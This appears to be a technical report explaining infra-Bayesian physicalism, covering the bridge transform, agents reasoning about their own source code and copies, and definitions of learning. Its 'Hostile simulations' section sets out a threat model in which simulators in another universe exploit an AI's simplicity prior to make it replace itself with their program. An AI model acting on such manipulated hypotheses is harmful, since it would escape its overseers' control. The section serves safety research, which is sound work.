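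Partial hypotheses also help when learners face each other. Kosoy and Pathak describe two players, Alice and Bob, who each try to learn the other's strategy from a known class. A strategy that can learn everything in the class may itself fall outside it, and then at least one player has no true hypothesis about the other. Alice can avoid this problem with a partial hypothesis that is true of Bob without describing his whole strategy. But the theorems then guarantee her only what she could secure against the worst behaviour her hypothesis allows. They don't ensure that the players will coordinate, even if both could gain by it.

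The theorems omit other features of embeddedness. The learner has a fixed set of arms and a known loss function, and it always survives to the next round or episode. Even in the trap experiment, an agent that has just received −1,000 continues as before. Newcomb-like problems could fit into Appel and Kosoy's framework, since an arm can be a whole policy and outcomes can depend on it in any way. But a robot with two motors and two possible frames has $2^{1023}$ deterministic policies for a ten-step episode, so it would need hypotheses that let it learn about many policies at once.

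Each of these learners also describes the world using its own arms and outcomes, so low regret doesn't give them common terms for comparing what they have learned. Infra-Bayesian physicalism is meant to provide those terms, but it doesn't yet have learning results of this kind.

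## Program outputs as a common domain of facts

Under infra-Bayesian physicalism, the robot with the camera and its neighbour with the microphone can both have beliefs about what programs output and which of those outputs the physical world depends on.

### Why programs rather than physics

Physical states are hard to use as a common subject for the two agents. Both are in the same room, and the positions of its particles don't depend on who is looking, but different theories describe the room in different terms. One hypothesis may be about tables and tennis balls, another about atoms and another about quantum fields. An agent that adopts a better theory also changes its list of possible physical states, and beliefs and goals that it stated in the old terms may then have no meaning in the new ones. This problem is known as an ontological crisis. For example, an agent that wants paperclips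 may predict best with a theory of quantum fields that has no term for a paperclip.

Kosoy and Appel reject requiring every theory to come with a translation into a fixed vocabulary of tables and paperclips, because the translation would be another bridge rule with the same faults. A short extra clause could make the fine-structure constant double when all the paperclips are red, as with the towel over the camera.

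Programs avoid both difficulties. A program that multiplies 7 by 9 outputs 63 whoever runs it, whether the universe is made of particles or fields. If the robot and its neighbour disagree about the 700th digit of π, they disagree about the same fact, and either can find the answer by calculating. They may write their programs in different languages, but a compiler can translate one language into the other, and the compiler's code doesn't need to refer to a camera, a microphone or anything else in the room.

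Program outputs are the same in every possible world, so they alone cannot tell an agent which world it is in. Seven times nine is 63 whether the lamp is on or off. Kosoy and Appel's domain therefore has a second part, which records what the physical world settles about program outputs. A world where somebody has multiplied 7 by 9 differs in this respect from one where nobody has. Some ordinary statements, such as "The lamp is on", aren't about programs and have only indirect equivalents. If a computer controls the lamp, both agents can ask what its control program outputs and whether anything physical depends on that output.

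### What the world settles about 7 × 9

Let *R* be a finite list of programs and Σ a finite set of possible outputs. A computational universe assigns one output to each program on the list, and the set of all computational universes is

$$\Gamma = \Sigma^R$$

Two programs that each output 0 or 1 give four computational universes: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Ten such programs give 1,024. The list can also include much larger programs, such as one that simulates a grid of cells for a million steps, or one that calculates how a particular brain would respond to a particular sight. Only one computational universe is correct about every output. An agent with limited computing power can't tell which one it is, so it is uncertain about program outputs much as it is about the lamp.

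Some programs never stop, so they never output anything. Kosoy told Filan that she and Appel worried about these programs at first, then realized that a computational universe can assign them an output anyway. No physical event could contradict this assignment, so the agent remains uncertain about it.

The manifest facts are the facts about program outputs that the physical world settles by running, or depending on, those programs. They are represented by a set α, which contains every computational universe that the physical world leaves open. If 7 × 9 is 63 in all of them, the physical world settles the product, and the computation is instantiated, meaning that the universe runs it. If α instead includes a universe for every possible output, such as 16, 42 or 63, then nothing physical depends on the answer. Nobody has worked out the product on a working calculator or in their head, or laid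 out 63 coins in 7 rows of 9. The product is still 63, but this fact isn't manifest.

The physical world can also settle an output only partly. If somebody has checked only that 7 × 9 is odd, α still includes universes in which the product is 61 or 15, but none in which it is 16 or 42. The physical world can also settle a relation between two programs' outputs without settling either output. If the lamp is on exactly when two programs give different outputs, seeing it on rules out the output pairs 00 and 11 but leaves 01 and 10 open. Kosoy and Appel call this entanglement between computations.

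A smaller α means more manifest facts. If α contains only one computational universe, the physical world settles every output on the list, and if α is the whole of Γ, it settles none. The true computational universe *y* must belong to α, since the physical world cannot rule out the truth. The common domain therefore consists of the pairs

$$\mathrm{el}\,\Gamma = \{(y, \alpha) : y \in \alpha\}$$

and an agent with a camera and an agent with a microphone can both state beliefs about these pairs.

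### Beliefs that link programs to physics

An agent has to infer α from what it believes about the physical world. A physicalist hypothesis has two components, Φ and Θ. Φ is a finite set of possible physical states, where a "state" can be a complete history of the universe. Each hypothesis has its own Φ, which might contain only "lamp on" and "lamp off", or every possible history of a small grid of cells. Θ is a joint belief about program outputs and physical states, formally a supracontribution over Γ × Φ that contains at least one full probability distribution.

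Θ has to be a joint belief about program outputs and physical states because the links between them reveal which programs are running. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy gave the example of a computer running a program whose output you don't know. You also don't know what number will appear on the screen, but you know that it will match the output. A belief that treated the two as unrelated would imply that no physical state ever reveals anything about a program.

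The agent doesn't need to know the correct links in advance. It can start with many hypotheses that contain different links, or none, and rely more on those that fit its evidence. Kosoy thinks the prior should favour simple hypotheses. She and Appel did not define such a prior for physicalist hypotheses, but she described one way to build it. It would resemble AIXI's prior but use programs that can consult an oracle, and the agent would be completely uncertain about the oracle's answers.

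### Two conditions on the bridge transform

The bridge transform turns Θ, a belief about pairs (*y*, *x*) of a computational universe and a physical state, into Br(Θ), a belief about triples (*y*, α, *x*). A contribution θ over triples belongs to Br(Θ) if and only if it meets what this report calls the truth condition and the swap condition.

- Truth condition: $\operatorname{supp}\theta \subseteq \mathrm{el}\,\Gamma \times \Phi$
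- Swap condition: for every function $s: \Gamma \to \Gamma$, the contribution $\theta_s$ belongs to Θ, where

$$\theta_s(y', x) = \sum_{\alpha \,\ni\, y'} \;\; \sum_{y \,:\, s(y) = y'} \theta(y, \alpha, x)$$

Under the truth condition, θ gives weight only to triples in which the true computational universe is among those left open.

The swap condition tests whether the universes in α are really open. The function *s* replaces each computational universe with another or leaves it unchanged. If *s*(*y*) is in α, the weight on (*y*, α, *x*) moves to (*s*(*y*), *x*). Otherwise, the weight disappears. The original hypothesis Θ must allow the result, $\theta_s$. This means that changing program outputs within the range that physics leaves open must not contradict Θ. For example, both 16 and 42 can be open for a physical state in a contribution only if Θ allows either answer to accompany that state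 with the same weight.

Kosoy and Appel offer this reading as an intuition, but it isn't how they arrived at the definition. They defend the transform mainly by its mathematical properties.

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I* proves that discarding α from Br(Θ) gives back exactly Θ. The transform therefore adds beliefs about manifest facts without changing what the agent already believed. Half of the proof applies the swap condition with an *s* that changes nothing. The other half starts with any contribution in Θ and attaches to each pair (*y*, *x*) the smallest possible set, α = {*y*}, so that every program counts as running. Any replacement for *y* falls outside α, so a swap can only delete weight. Because Θ is downward-closed, it contains the reduced contribution. The same argument shows that Br(Θ) always includes the possibility that the universe runs every program on the list.

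### A lamp that depends on one program

Suppose there is only one program, which outputs 0 or 1. The lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and with probability 0.2 if it is 0. The robot is totally uncertain about the output. Writing $\varphi(x \mid y)$ for the probability of lamp state *x* given output *y*, its hypothesis consists of every contribution that satisfies

$$\theta(y, x) \le q(y)\,\varphi(x \mid y), \qquad q(0) + q(1) \le 1$$

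for some non-negative weights *q*(0) and *q*(1). The set α can be {0}, {1} or {0, 1}. If it is {0, 1}, the physical world leaves the output open, so the universe does not run the program.

The swap condition limits the weight on "not run". If *s* changes every output to 1, all of the "not run" weight moves to output 1, where the hypothesis allows at most 0.9 with the lamp on and 0.1 with it off. If *s* changes every output to 0, the limits are 0.2 with the lamp on and 0.8 with it off. Both sets of limits apply, so the "not run" weight is at most 0.2 with the lamp on and 0.1 with it off, a total of 0.3. The table shows how the probabilities divide at this maximum.

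| Program's output | Lamp | Probability given the output | Share with the program not run | Share with the program run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 1 | Off | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | On | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | Off | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. For the two lamp distributions, it is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Kosoy and Appel prove that, for one program with two possible outputs and total uncertainty between them, the upper probability that the universe does not run the program is

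$$1 - d_{TV}\big(\varphi(\cdot \mid 0),\, \varphi(\cdot \mid 1)\big) = 1 - 0.7 = 0.3$$

A simple mechanism would produce these figures. Suppose that 30% of the time the lamp comes on with probability two thirds, whatever the program outputs. The other 70% of the time, it comes on if the output is 1 and stays off if the output is 0. The lamp is then on with probability 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9 if the output is 1, and 0.2 if the output is 0. If on each occasion the lamp either depends on the output or does not, it must depend on it at least 70% of the time to match both probabilities.

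Since the transform always allows that the program is running, the probability that it runs can be anywhere from 0.7 to 1. If the lamp behaved the same way for both outputs, the range would be from 0 to 1. If it always copied the output, the program would certainly be running.

Kosoy told Filan, in summary, that the universe runs a program when the program's different possible outputs would make the physical world look different. Philosophers have long looked for a criterion of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* discusses what distinguishes a genuine computer from a rock. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that any ordinary physical object goes through the steps of any finite computation if its successive states are suitably labelled. Labels don't matter under Kosoy's criterion. A rock isn't multiplying 7 by 9 if a different product would leave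 the rock exactly as it is.

But this answer depends on what would happen if 7 × 9 had a different value, and no experiment can test that. Someone could propose that the rock is at 20°C if the product is 63 and at 30°C if it is 42. This hypothesis fits a rock at 20°C and implies that the rock's temperature reveals the product. Only the preference for simple hypotheses counts against it. The bridge transform determines which programs run under a given hypothesis, but it cannot correct a hypothesis that links programs to physics incorrectly.

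### Why the belief has to be imprecise

In the lamp example, the robot did not assign a probability to either output. Suppose it now considers 0 and 1 equally likely, and the lamp comes on half the time regardless of the program. The hypothesis is generated by a single distribution, which puts 0.25 on each combination of output and lamp state. Nothing physical depends on the program, so one would expect the transform to allow that the program isn't running.

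Suppose a full probability distribution in Br(Θ) puts some weight on "output 1, lamp on, program not run". Discarding α must give back the original distribution, so output 0 with the lamp on already has its full 0.25. A swap that changes every output to 0 also moves the "not run" weight there and pushes the total above 0.25. The hypothesis doesn't allow this, so every full distribution has the program running.

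A contribution with missing weight can still include "not run", but it must give up at least one unit of weight elsewhere for each unit it puts there. In this example, it could put 0.5 on "not run" only by losing the other 0.5. Kosoy has accordingly said that, under Bayesian hypotheses, "more or less" all programs are always running. A precise probability prevents weight from moving between outputs, and under the swap condition any such obstacle counts as a sign that the physical world depends on the program.

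The effect is even stronger when the robot is certain. If a hypothesis gives weight only to computational universes in which 2 + 2 is 4, the answer is the same in every universe in every possible α, so the sum counts as manifest whatever happens physically. Manifest facts may therefore not be objective, since they seem to depend on what the agent already knows.

Partial imprecision gives intermediate results. Suppose the lamp still does not depend on the program and the robot thinks the chance of output 1 is between 40% and 60%. By the swap condition, the weight on "not run" plus the weight on "run with output 1" is at most 0.6, and so is the weight on "not run" plus the weight on "run with output 0". In a full distribution, the three weights sum to 1, so these two totals add up to 1 plus the "not run" weight. That weight is therefore at most 0.2, which is also the width of the robot's range.

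An agent also needs imprecision to consider what would follow from different outputs. To examine the case in which the program outputs 1, it keeps only the contributions that give no weight to output 0. In the original lamp example, these include a full distribution in which the lamp is on with probability 0.9. With a precise 50% chance of each output, at most half of the weight would remain. An agent certain that the output is 0 would have no weight left, so the expected loss would be zero, the best possible value. This would be a serious problem when the program is the agent itself, because every action it was certain it wouldn't take would look optimal.

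Under this requirement, a physicalist agent can't give precise odds for a digit of π while leaving open whether anything computes that digit. Someone who hasn't calculated the 700th digit may reasonably give each of the ten possibilities a 10% chance. But if the agent writes those odds into its hypothesis, every full distribution in the result treats the digit as something the universe computes. Kosoy accepts this, arguing that it makes sense to ask whether the universe is running a program only if one is uncertain about the program's output in a way that no single probability captures.

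### More detail can only reveal more

The bridge transform can establish that a program is running, but never that it isn't. Kosoy explained to Filan that the world can be described in terms of tennis balls, bacteria, atoms or quantum fields, and that there may be something smaller than quantum fields that nobody has discovered. Any description might therefore omit details that depend on further programs. This makes it hard for the 2021 transform to represent a wish that some program not run. A revised version from 2025 addresses this problem.

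Suppose the program's output affects three successive frames. Given the output, the lamp is on in each frame independently, with the same probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 as before. A hypothesis that records only the first frame gives an upper probability of 0.3 that the program isn't running. Recording two frames reduces this to 0.23, and recording all three to about 0.13. The robot's original description was correct but left out some evidence.

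Kosoy and Appel prove a general version of this result. If the agent applies the transform to a detailed hypothesis and then forgets the extra detail, the resulting set of contributions is contained in the set it would have obtained from the coarse hypothesis. Extra detail can therefore rule out the possibility that a program isn't running, but cannot introduce it. The same is true when the agent makes its hypothesis more specific by removing contributions from Θ.

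Some details can be added to a hypothesis without changing the upper probability. Suppose a moth visits the lamp half the time when it is on and never when it is off. Adding the moth leaves the upper probability at 0.3, because the moth depends on the program only through the lamp. Anyone who knew the state of the lamp could simulate the moth without running the program again.

The transform is also provably idempotent, meaning that applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. After the first application, the agent discards the physical state *x*, keeps the pair (*y*, α), and applies the transform again with α in place of *x*. The second application yields the same manifest facts, so α must already contain everything that the physical state revealed about programs.

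One reader asked what the physical states contribute, since the agent discards them before it calculates any losses. Kosoy replied that beliefs about program outputs alone would not be enough, because losses also depend on which facts are manifest. She conceded that one could perhaps rebuild the theory using beliefs about pairs (*y*, α) from the start, as long as the bridge transform left those beliefs unchanged. She keeps the physical states because the agent needs a good prior, and the right one probably favours hypotheses that are simple descriptions of physics and programs together.

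Whether program outputs can serve as a common domain also depends on what happens when agents have different lists of programs. If the robot's list contains a program that always outputs the opposite of another, removing it loses nothing, because the robot can work out the missing output. Omitting an independent program can lose information. In the earlier example, a lamp is on exactly when two programs give different outputs. If the robot lists only one of them and is totally uncertain about the other, the lamp may be on or off whatever the listed program outputs, so the robot cannot conclude that the program is running. Its neighbour lists both programs, so it can tell from the lamp whether their outputs differ and, given the true output of the second, work out the first. Kosoy and Appel's result for such cases implies that if both agents start from the same hypothesis, the shorter list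 gives a vaguer answer that is still compatible with the answer from the longer one.

An agent also gets the same result whether it learns a mathematical fact before or after applying the transform. For example, if the robot proves that a program outputs 1, it can remove the computational universes in which the output is 0 and then apply the transform. Or it can apply the transform first and then remove those universes, both from the candidates for the true universe and from every α.

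### Combining hypotheses about different physics

An agent usually has a prior over many hypotheses, and their physical states may have nothing in common. One might describe the lamp as on or off while another describes electromagnetic fields, so the agent cannot simply average its beliefs about physical states. But once it has applied the transform to each hypothesis and discarded the physical states, all its beliefs are about the same pairs (*y*, α). It can then average them using the prior probability $\zeta_i$ of each hypothesis:

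$$\mathrm{Br}(\zeta) = \sum_i \zeta_i \,\mathrm{pr}_{\mathrm{el}\,\Gamma}\, \mathrm{Br}(\Theta_i)$$

where "pr" means that the agent keeps only the pair (*y*, α). For example, suppose the on-or-off hypothesis gives an upper probability of 0.3 that a program isn't running, and the hypothesis about fields gives 0.05. If the agent considers them equally likely, the combined figure is 0.175.

The order of averaging and applying the transform matters even when the hypotheses use the same physical states. Suppose the agent considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under one, the lamp is on exactly when the program outputs 1, and under the other, it is on exactly when the program outputs 0. Under either hypothesis, the lamp reveals the output, so the program is certainly running. But if the agent averages the two before applying the transform, the mixture allows the lamp to be on with probability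 1/2 whatever the output. Averaging has removed the information about how the lamp depends on the program, so the transform then allows the program not to be running.

Kosoy and Appel avoid this by treating the physical states of different hypotheses as distinct, as though each state were labeled with its hypothesis. They prove that averaging before the transform then gives the same result as averaging after it. The formula above is therefore the ordinary bridge transform applied to one large hypothesis that contains all the others.

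*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* tests the construction on quantum mechanics, which gives probabilities for the result of each measurement but no joint probabilities for measurements that can't be made together, such as those of a particle's exact position and momentum. The toy model contains a quantum environment and an agent, which consists of a policy and a memory tape for its observations. For each policy, the hypothesis gives every measurable quantity its standard quantum probabilities but leaves the correlations between quantities unspecified. The agent is totally uncertain about its own policy. The bridge transform then gives the agent's beliefs about which copies of itself the universe runs, where different copies have different observations on their tapes. According to Kosoy, every copy's observations agree with the usual quantum statistics in the long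 run, provided that interactions with the surroundings keep the copies' histories separate. She adds that this result still needs to be checked with the revised transform.

The original theorems assume finite lists of programs and finite sets of physical states, so a small change in the hypothesis causes only a small change in the transformed belief. This fails when physical quantities vary continuously. Suppose the lamp's brightness is exactly 0.5 if a program outputs 0 and 0.5 + δ if it outputs 1. For any nonzero δ, the exact brightness determines the output, so the program is certainly running. When δ reaches zero, the transform suddenly allows the program not to be running. A program that changes the brightness by a trillionth therefore counts as running as fully as one that switches the lamp on and off. Kosoy and Appel think a weaker form of continuity holds in the infinite case.

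Even in the finite version, ten programs with two possible outputs each give 1,024 computational universes. These have $2^{1024}$ subsets, and α could be any of them except the empty one. Kosoy and Appel did not work out how much computing power an agent would need to apply or approximate the transform.

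## How an agent reasons about its own program and its copies

A physicalist agent can use the bridge transform to work out which programs the universe runs under a given hypothesis, and one of those programs may be the agent itself. The robot's program takes a history of motor commands and frames as input and returns the next command. If the universe runs this program on a history that ends with a bright frame, then somewhere the robot sees a bright frame. The robot can therefore look for its own program and doesn't need a bridge rule that picks out its camera.

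### A program that can read its own text

To look for its program, the robot has to know the program's text. It can get the text by quining, a technique named after the philosopher W. V. Quine, in which a program stores only part of its text, along with instructions for rebuilding the whole from that part. A program that stored a full copy of itself would seem to need another copy inside the first, and so on forever. An English equivalent of quining is the command: Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who obeys it writes out the entire command again. Once a program has rebuilt its text, it can use the text in further calculations.

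The robot knows the text of its own code but not the code's output, just as a person can read a one-page program that calculates the 700th digit of π and still not know the digit. The robot's hypotheses leave the output totally uncertain.

Kosoy described the search to Filan with the example of an agent that wonders whether it will see a red room. The agent imagines that its program outputs "lift the left hand" when given the sight of a red room, and then that it outputs "lift the right hand" instead. If a hypothesis describes different physical worlds in the two cases, then under that hypothesis the universe runs the program on that input, and the agent will see a red room. An agent that has already seen a red room knows that the universe runs its program on that input, and this counts against any hypothesis under which it doesn't.

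People don't know their own source code, but Kosoy argues that they can still use the theory because it recommends a procedure, and the procedure can quine its own text even if the person carrying it out cannot. The theory can also give more than one recommendation for the same problem, because many programs can fit the description "obtain your own text and then choose the best policy", and they may not all choose the same policy.

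### Scoring a policy

Let *G* be the robot's program, and let $G_y(h)$ be the action that the computational universe *y* assigns to it on history *h*. To score a policy π, the robot applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis in its prior ζ and averages the results. It keeps only the contributions under which its program behaves as π says, and takes the largest expected loss among them:

$$L_{\text{pol}}(\pi) = \max_{\substack{\theta \in \mathrm{Br}(\zeta) \\ \operatorname{supp}\theta \subseteq C^\pi}} \; \sum_{(y,\alpha)} \theta(y,\alpha)\, L(y,\alpha)$$

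The set $C^\pi$ contains the pairs (*y*, α) in which the program counts as following π. The robot then adopts the policy with the lowest score.

This rule needs no addition to handle the computer under the table, which lights the lamp whenever its copy of the robot's program picks the left motor. When the robot considers "left", it keeps only computational universes in which the copy also picks left, so the lamp is on in all of them. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* therefore describes physicalist agents as using functional decision theory.

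### False memories

The simplest choice of $C^\pi$, the naive one, requires $G_y(h) = \pi(h)$ for every history *h*. Updateless decision theory suggests this condition, but the condition makes the agent responsible for what its program does on invented histories.

Suppose the robot remembers running its left motor ten times and seeing ten bright frames. Under one hypothesis, with a prior weight of 0.3, these memories are accurate, and the robot's loss will be 0 if it runs the left motor again and 1 if it runs the right. Under the other, with a prior weight of 0.7, a prankster has started the robot's program with these memories, which are false, and will cause a loss of 1 if the program outputs "left" and 0 if it outputs "right".

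| Motor after the ten remembered frames | Score under the naive condition | Score under the fair condition |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Right | 0.3 | 1 |

Under the naive condition, the robot runs the right motor and ignores its memories of the lamp. A similar prankster is conceivable for any history, so Kosoy and Appel argue that such an agent could never learn, because learning requires trusting one's own memory.

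Their alternative, the fair condition, makes the robot responsible only for histories that it could have lived through:

$$C^\pi_{\text{fair}} = \{(y,\alpha) \in \mathrm{el}\,\Gamma : G_y(h) = \pi(h) \text{ for every } h \in H_{y,\alpha}\}$$

A history *h* belongs to $H_{y,\alpha}$ if it meets two conditions. First, at every earlier step in *h*, the program must output the action that *h* records in all the computational universes in α. This means the universe must have run the program at each of those steps, with the remembered result. Second, when *h* records a result from the computer on which Kosoy and Appel's agent can run other programs, that result must be correct according to *y*. The agent therefore isn't responsible for a history in which the computer gave 64 as the product of 7 and 9.

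The prankster's history fails the first test because nobody ran the program on the ten earlier steps. The robot then treats the output of the prankster's copy as an outside event, and Murphy can set that output to "left" whichever policy the robot follows. The second hypothesis adds 0.7 to both scores, so it no longer affects the choice. The robot therefore trusts its memories and runs the left motor.

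Only the sequence of inputs and outputs has to be continuous. Kosoy told Filan that an agent can sleep or be anaesthetised and still have a continuous history if it resumes from the same point. The robot is also responsible for what it does in a simulation, even if there was never a real lamp, provided that someone starts its program from an empty history and runs every later step in turn.

Kosoy and Appel call the fair definition tentative because they have only one result that supports it. They proved that $C^\pi_{\text{fair}}$ depends only on what the policy does after histories it could produce, not on what it would do after remembering an action it never takes. They hoped a regret bound would provide a stronger justification.

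### Where the Cartesian calculation still holds

If an agent is separate from its environment, a physicalist calculation should agree with the ordinary one. Suppose the robot acts once, sees a frame and acts again. The left motor gives a bright frame 90% of the time and the right motor 20% of the time. The five possible inputs to the robot's program are the empty history and the four combinations of a first motor and a frame. Each input has two possible outputs, so there are 32 computational universes, one for each deterministic policy.

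Suppose the robot runs the left motor, sees a bright frame and runs the right motor. These events show what the program outputs on the empty history and on "left, bright", but not on the other three inputs, so α can contain up to eight computational universes. The histories that occur are therefore the only inputs on which the universe must run the program. If a dark frame has a loss of 1, a policy that begins with the left motor has an expected loss of 0.1 and one that begins with the right motor has an expected loss of 0.8. An ordinary Cartesian calculation gives the same figures.

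Kosoy and Appel prove that the two calculations agree for every causal law, meaning one under which a policy affects events only through the actions the agent actually takes. The result covers a selfish agent, whose loss depends only on its own actions and observations. It also holds when the agent has a computer, provided the other programs' outputs don't depend on the agent's policy.

This condition excludes an agent that uses its computer to simulate itself. Suppose the robot runs its own program on the history "left, dark" to find out how it would react to a dark frame. From the Cartesian viewpoint, the camera has recorded nothing and the robot's loss is unaffected. A physicalist robot should expect to experience the dark frame, because the universe has now run its program on that input. Thinking about an unpleasant future in enough detail would therefore cause the agent to experience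 it. An agent can avoid this by reasoning more roughly. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* points out that heuristics can narrow down a program's output without running the program in full.

The two calculations also diverge when a predictor simulates the agent. If Omega decides whether to fill a box by simulating the agent seeing it full, a selfish physicalist agent counts the simulated observation among its experiences. Pseudocausality is enough for the original theory to handle predictors, but it doesn't make the two calculations agree here. Kosoy and Appel regard the discrepancy as an artifact and expect that a non-selfish loss function could avoid it, for example by counting only the copies outside any simulation.

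### Copies, and worlds without the agent

A hypothesis can imply that the universe runs the agent's program in many places. Philosophers disagree about whether an observer should consider a universe with ten copies of that observer ten times as likely as a universe with one. Physicalist agents give the two universes equal weight, because the set α records whether the universe determines the program's output on a given input, but not how many times it does so.

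Kosoy defended this to Filan by arguing that no such count exists. Two servers that run the same AI in separate rooms look like two copies, and they still do if someone moves them into the same room. Yet a single computer might calculate every byte twice to guard against errors caused by cosmic rays, or it might have thicker wires, and it is unclear at what point two copies become one. But if the universe runs the program on inputs from both a red room and a green room, the inputs differ, and the agent's loss can depend on each of them.

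The agent doesn't assume that it exists, so theories about its origins can affect its choices. Suppose the robot gives equal prior weight to two theories of how robots come to exist. Under the first, the chance that the universe runs its program is at least 90%, and the left motor is correct. Under the second, the chance is at least 1%, and the right motor is correct. The loss is 0 if the robot exists and uses the correct motor, and 1 otherwise. The worst-case expected loss is then 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55 for the left motor and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.995 for the right. The robot therefore chooses the left motor, as though the first theory were 90 times as likely as the second. A world in which its program never runs adds the same amount to every policy's loss, so the robot can ignore that world.

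A hypothesis also has little influence on decisions if it describes a universe so large and varied that it runs the robot's program on every possible history. Every experience then occurs whatever the policy is, so changing the policy hardly affects the loss. Kosoy and Appel note exceptions, such as a loss that depends only on the agent's actions, but they consider these contrived. The argument is only about influence on decisions and doesn't imply that our universe is unlikely to be like this.

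### Robots that multiply

Copying also raises a problem for learning, which Kosoy addresses with ordinary rather than physicalist infra-Bayesianism. She starts from Yudkowsky's "anthropic trilemma", a puzzle about what someone should expect to experience if others can copy and alter minds.

Suppose a robot in a dark place always moves to a bright one. A robot in a bright place always splits into two, and one stays in the bright place while the other moves to a dark one. The first robot starts in the dark. After two steps there are two robots, and half of them remember "dark, bright, bright". After three steps there are three, and two thirds have memories that begin this way. The share is 3/5 after the next step, then 5/8, and it settles near 62%. So no single set of probabilities for the first three places is correct for a randomly chosen robot at every step.

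Kosoy first offered this as a case that no Bayesian hypothesis could capture, then corrected herself. When the robots have no choices and there are finitely many states, a hypothesis based on the long-run shares works. It stops working when the robots have choices. Suppose each robot tosses a fair coin, and the robots' policy then duplicates either every robot that got heads or every robot that got tails. Two thirds of the robots will remember heads under the first policy and one third under the second. The apparent chance of heads therefore depends on an action that comes after the toss, and an ordinary environment cannot represent this.

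The same kind of dependence occurs in Newcomb's problem, so Kosoy reuses the solution. Murphy picks a moment and guesses the robots' policy up to that point. He then simulates the whole population, picks one robot at random and has the agent experience that robot's history. As before, any departure from the guess counts as a contradiction. This hypothesis correctly describes what the average robot sees at any moment. Kosoy concludes that if the hypothesis is learnable, the average robot will learn it and eventually do about as well as it allows. She believes this is also the best average the population could achieve but has not verified it.

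The argument requires averaging over robots, but any fixed weighting works. Kosoy compares the choice of weighting to a frame of reference in physics, and says that an agent can be rational under all weightings at once. This fits the physicalist claim that there is no correct number of copies. Her toy model leaves out complications such as robots that lose their memories.

### Hostile simulations

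Bridge rules create a security problem first described by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Suppose intelligent beings in another universe, which has simple laws of physics, want to influence ours. They guess that people here will build a powerful AI, and they simulate what it would observe. They write the results somewhere that takes few words to specify, such as the spins of particular electrons.

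The AI now has two explanations for its observations. The first is that it is a machine on Earth, and this hypothesis must include a long bridge rule that locates its camera. The second is that its observations are the record in the electrons, which needs only a short bridge rule. If the second hypothesis is 100 bits shorter overall, an agent that weights hypotheses by simplicity considers it $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) times as likely. As with the towel over the camera, experience doesn't correct the imbalance.

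The simulators can exploit this by changing their simulation when they choose. They might make something wonderful happen in it if the AI replaces itself with a program they have designed, and something terrible happen if it doesn't. The AI learns that the hypothesis was false when these events don't occur in the real world, but by then it has already replaced itself. Kosoy told Filan that the scenario sounds absurd but seems more convincing the more one thinks about it. An AI that only makes predictions is also vulnerable, because the simulators can choose a prediction that leads people to do something irreversible.

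Dropping bridge rules removes most of the simulators' advantage. A physicalist AI looks for its own source code under both hypotheses, so the true hypothesis is no longer lengthened by a description of one camera. The simulators may still have an advantage if their physics is simpler than ours. If their hypothesis were 10 bits shorter as a result, for example, it would be about a thousand times as likely. Kosoy and Appel claim only that hostile hypotheses would no longer be overwhelmingly likely. They suggest that a defence based on consensus among hypotheses would then be possible, but they don't develop one. Their claim also depends on the simplicity prior, which they left undefined.

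A Cartesian agent might escape the trap by discovering physicalism for itself. It would need a hypothesis that includes its own source code, and that hypothesis has a smaller prior weight the longer the code is. AIXI is uncomputable, so it has no finite code to include. Kosoy later noticed that an agent with access to a computer might get around this problem if the computer could run a short version of the agent's program. She still sees some advantage in making the agent a physicalist from the start.

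### What it would mean for such an agent to learn

Nobody appears to have proved a regret bound for a physicalist agent. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's overview of her research programme, defines learning a fact as coming to act optimally given that fact, so an agent without a regret bound has no guarantee that it learns anything. Kosoy told Filan that she and Appel expected they could prove some very simple bounds. For example, if the agent could run an experiment, at no loss, to find out which universe it is in, it should do as well as if it had known from the start. About a year after publishing the theory, she wrote that she had made little progress on its open problems and had mostly worked on bandits. The more recent regret bounds also concern Cartesian learners, and *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* still describes the framework as "somewhat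 tentative".

Irreversible actions, or traps, cause much of the difficulty. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the example of an agent that must choose between two first moves. In one world, the first move leads to permanent heaven and the second to permanent hell, and in another world the outcomes are swapped. If the agent doesn't know which world it is in, either move gives it maximal regret in one of them, and choosing by coin toss gives it half the maximal regret in both. A Cartesian theorist can study only problems without traps. This restriction is less natural for a physicalist agent, since the theory was developed partly because the world can destroy the agent.

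Kosoy has proposed a definition of learning in which the agent learns only mathematics, which it can explore by running programs. It keeps its prior about physics and doesn't try to learn which physical universe it inhabits. The agent consists of a Learner, a Simulator and a Controller. During training, the Learner runs programs on the Simulator and receives no information from outside. After τ steps, the Learner writes a program for the Controller, which then deals with the outside world. Testing a plan in the Simulator can't cause the agent irreversible harm, and an agent that knows enough mathematics can work out which plan is best under its physical prior.

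Leaving aside an allowance for random choices, the agent counts as learning a mathematical hypothesis Θ if

$$\sum_{\tau<N} \left(\ell_\tau - \ell^*_\tau\right) \;\le\; \varepsilon(\Theta, N) \sum_{\tau<N} p_\tau$$

where ε shrinks to zero as *N* grows. Here $\ell_\tau$ is the agent's expected loss with τ steps of training, and $\ell^*_\tau$ is the lowest loss it could have had by behaving differently in that run alone. The number $p_\tau$ is the upper probability that the universe contains a copy of the agent that has followed its plan so far. If the agent has only a 1% chance of existing, its average regret must be 100 times smaller than if its existence were certain. Without this factor, an agent could meet the standard simply by being unlikely to exist.

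The allowance for random choices is necessary because a learner often has to sample at random. Otherwise, Murphy could make programs misbehave in exactly the cases the learner checks. But if an agent makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 runs and the universe contains 10,000 copies with independent random choices, some copy will almost certainly make that mistake. Kosoy's definition is therefore lenient toward a policy that is close to one with a low loss.

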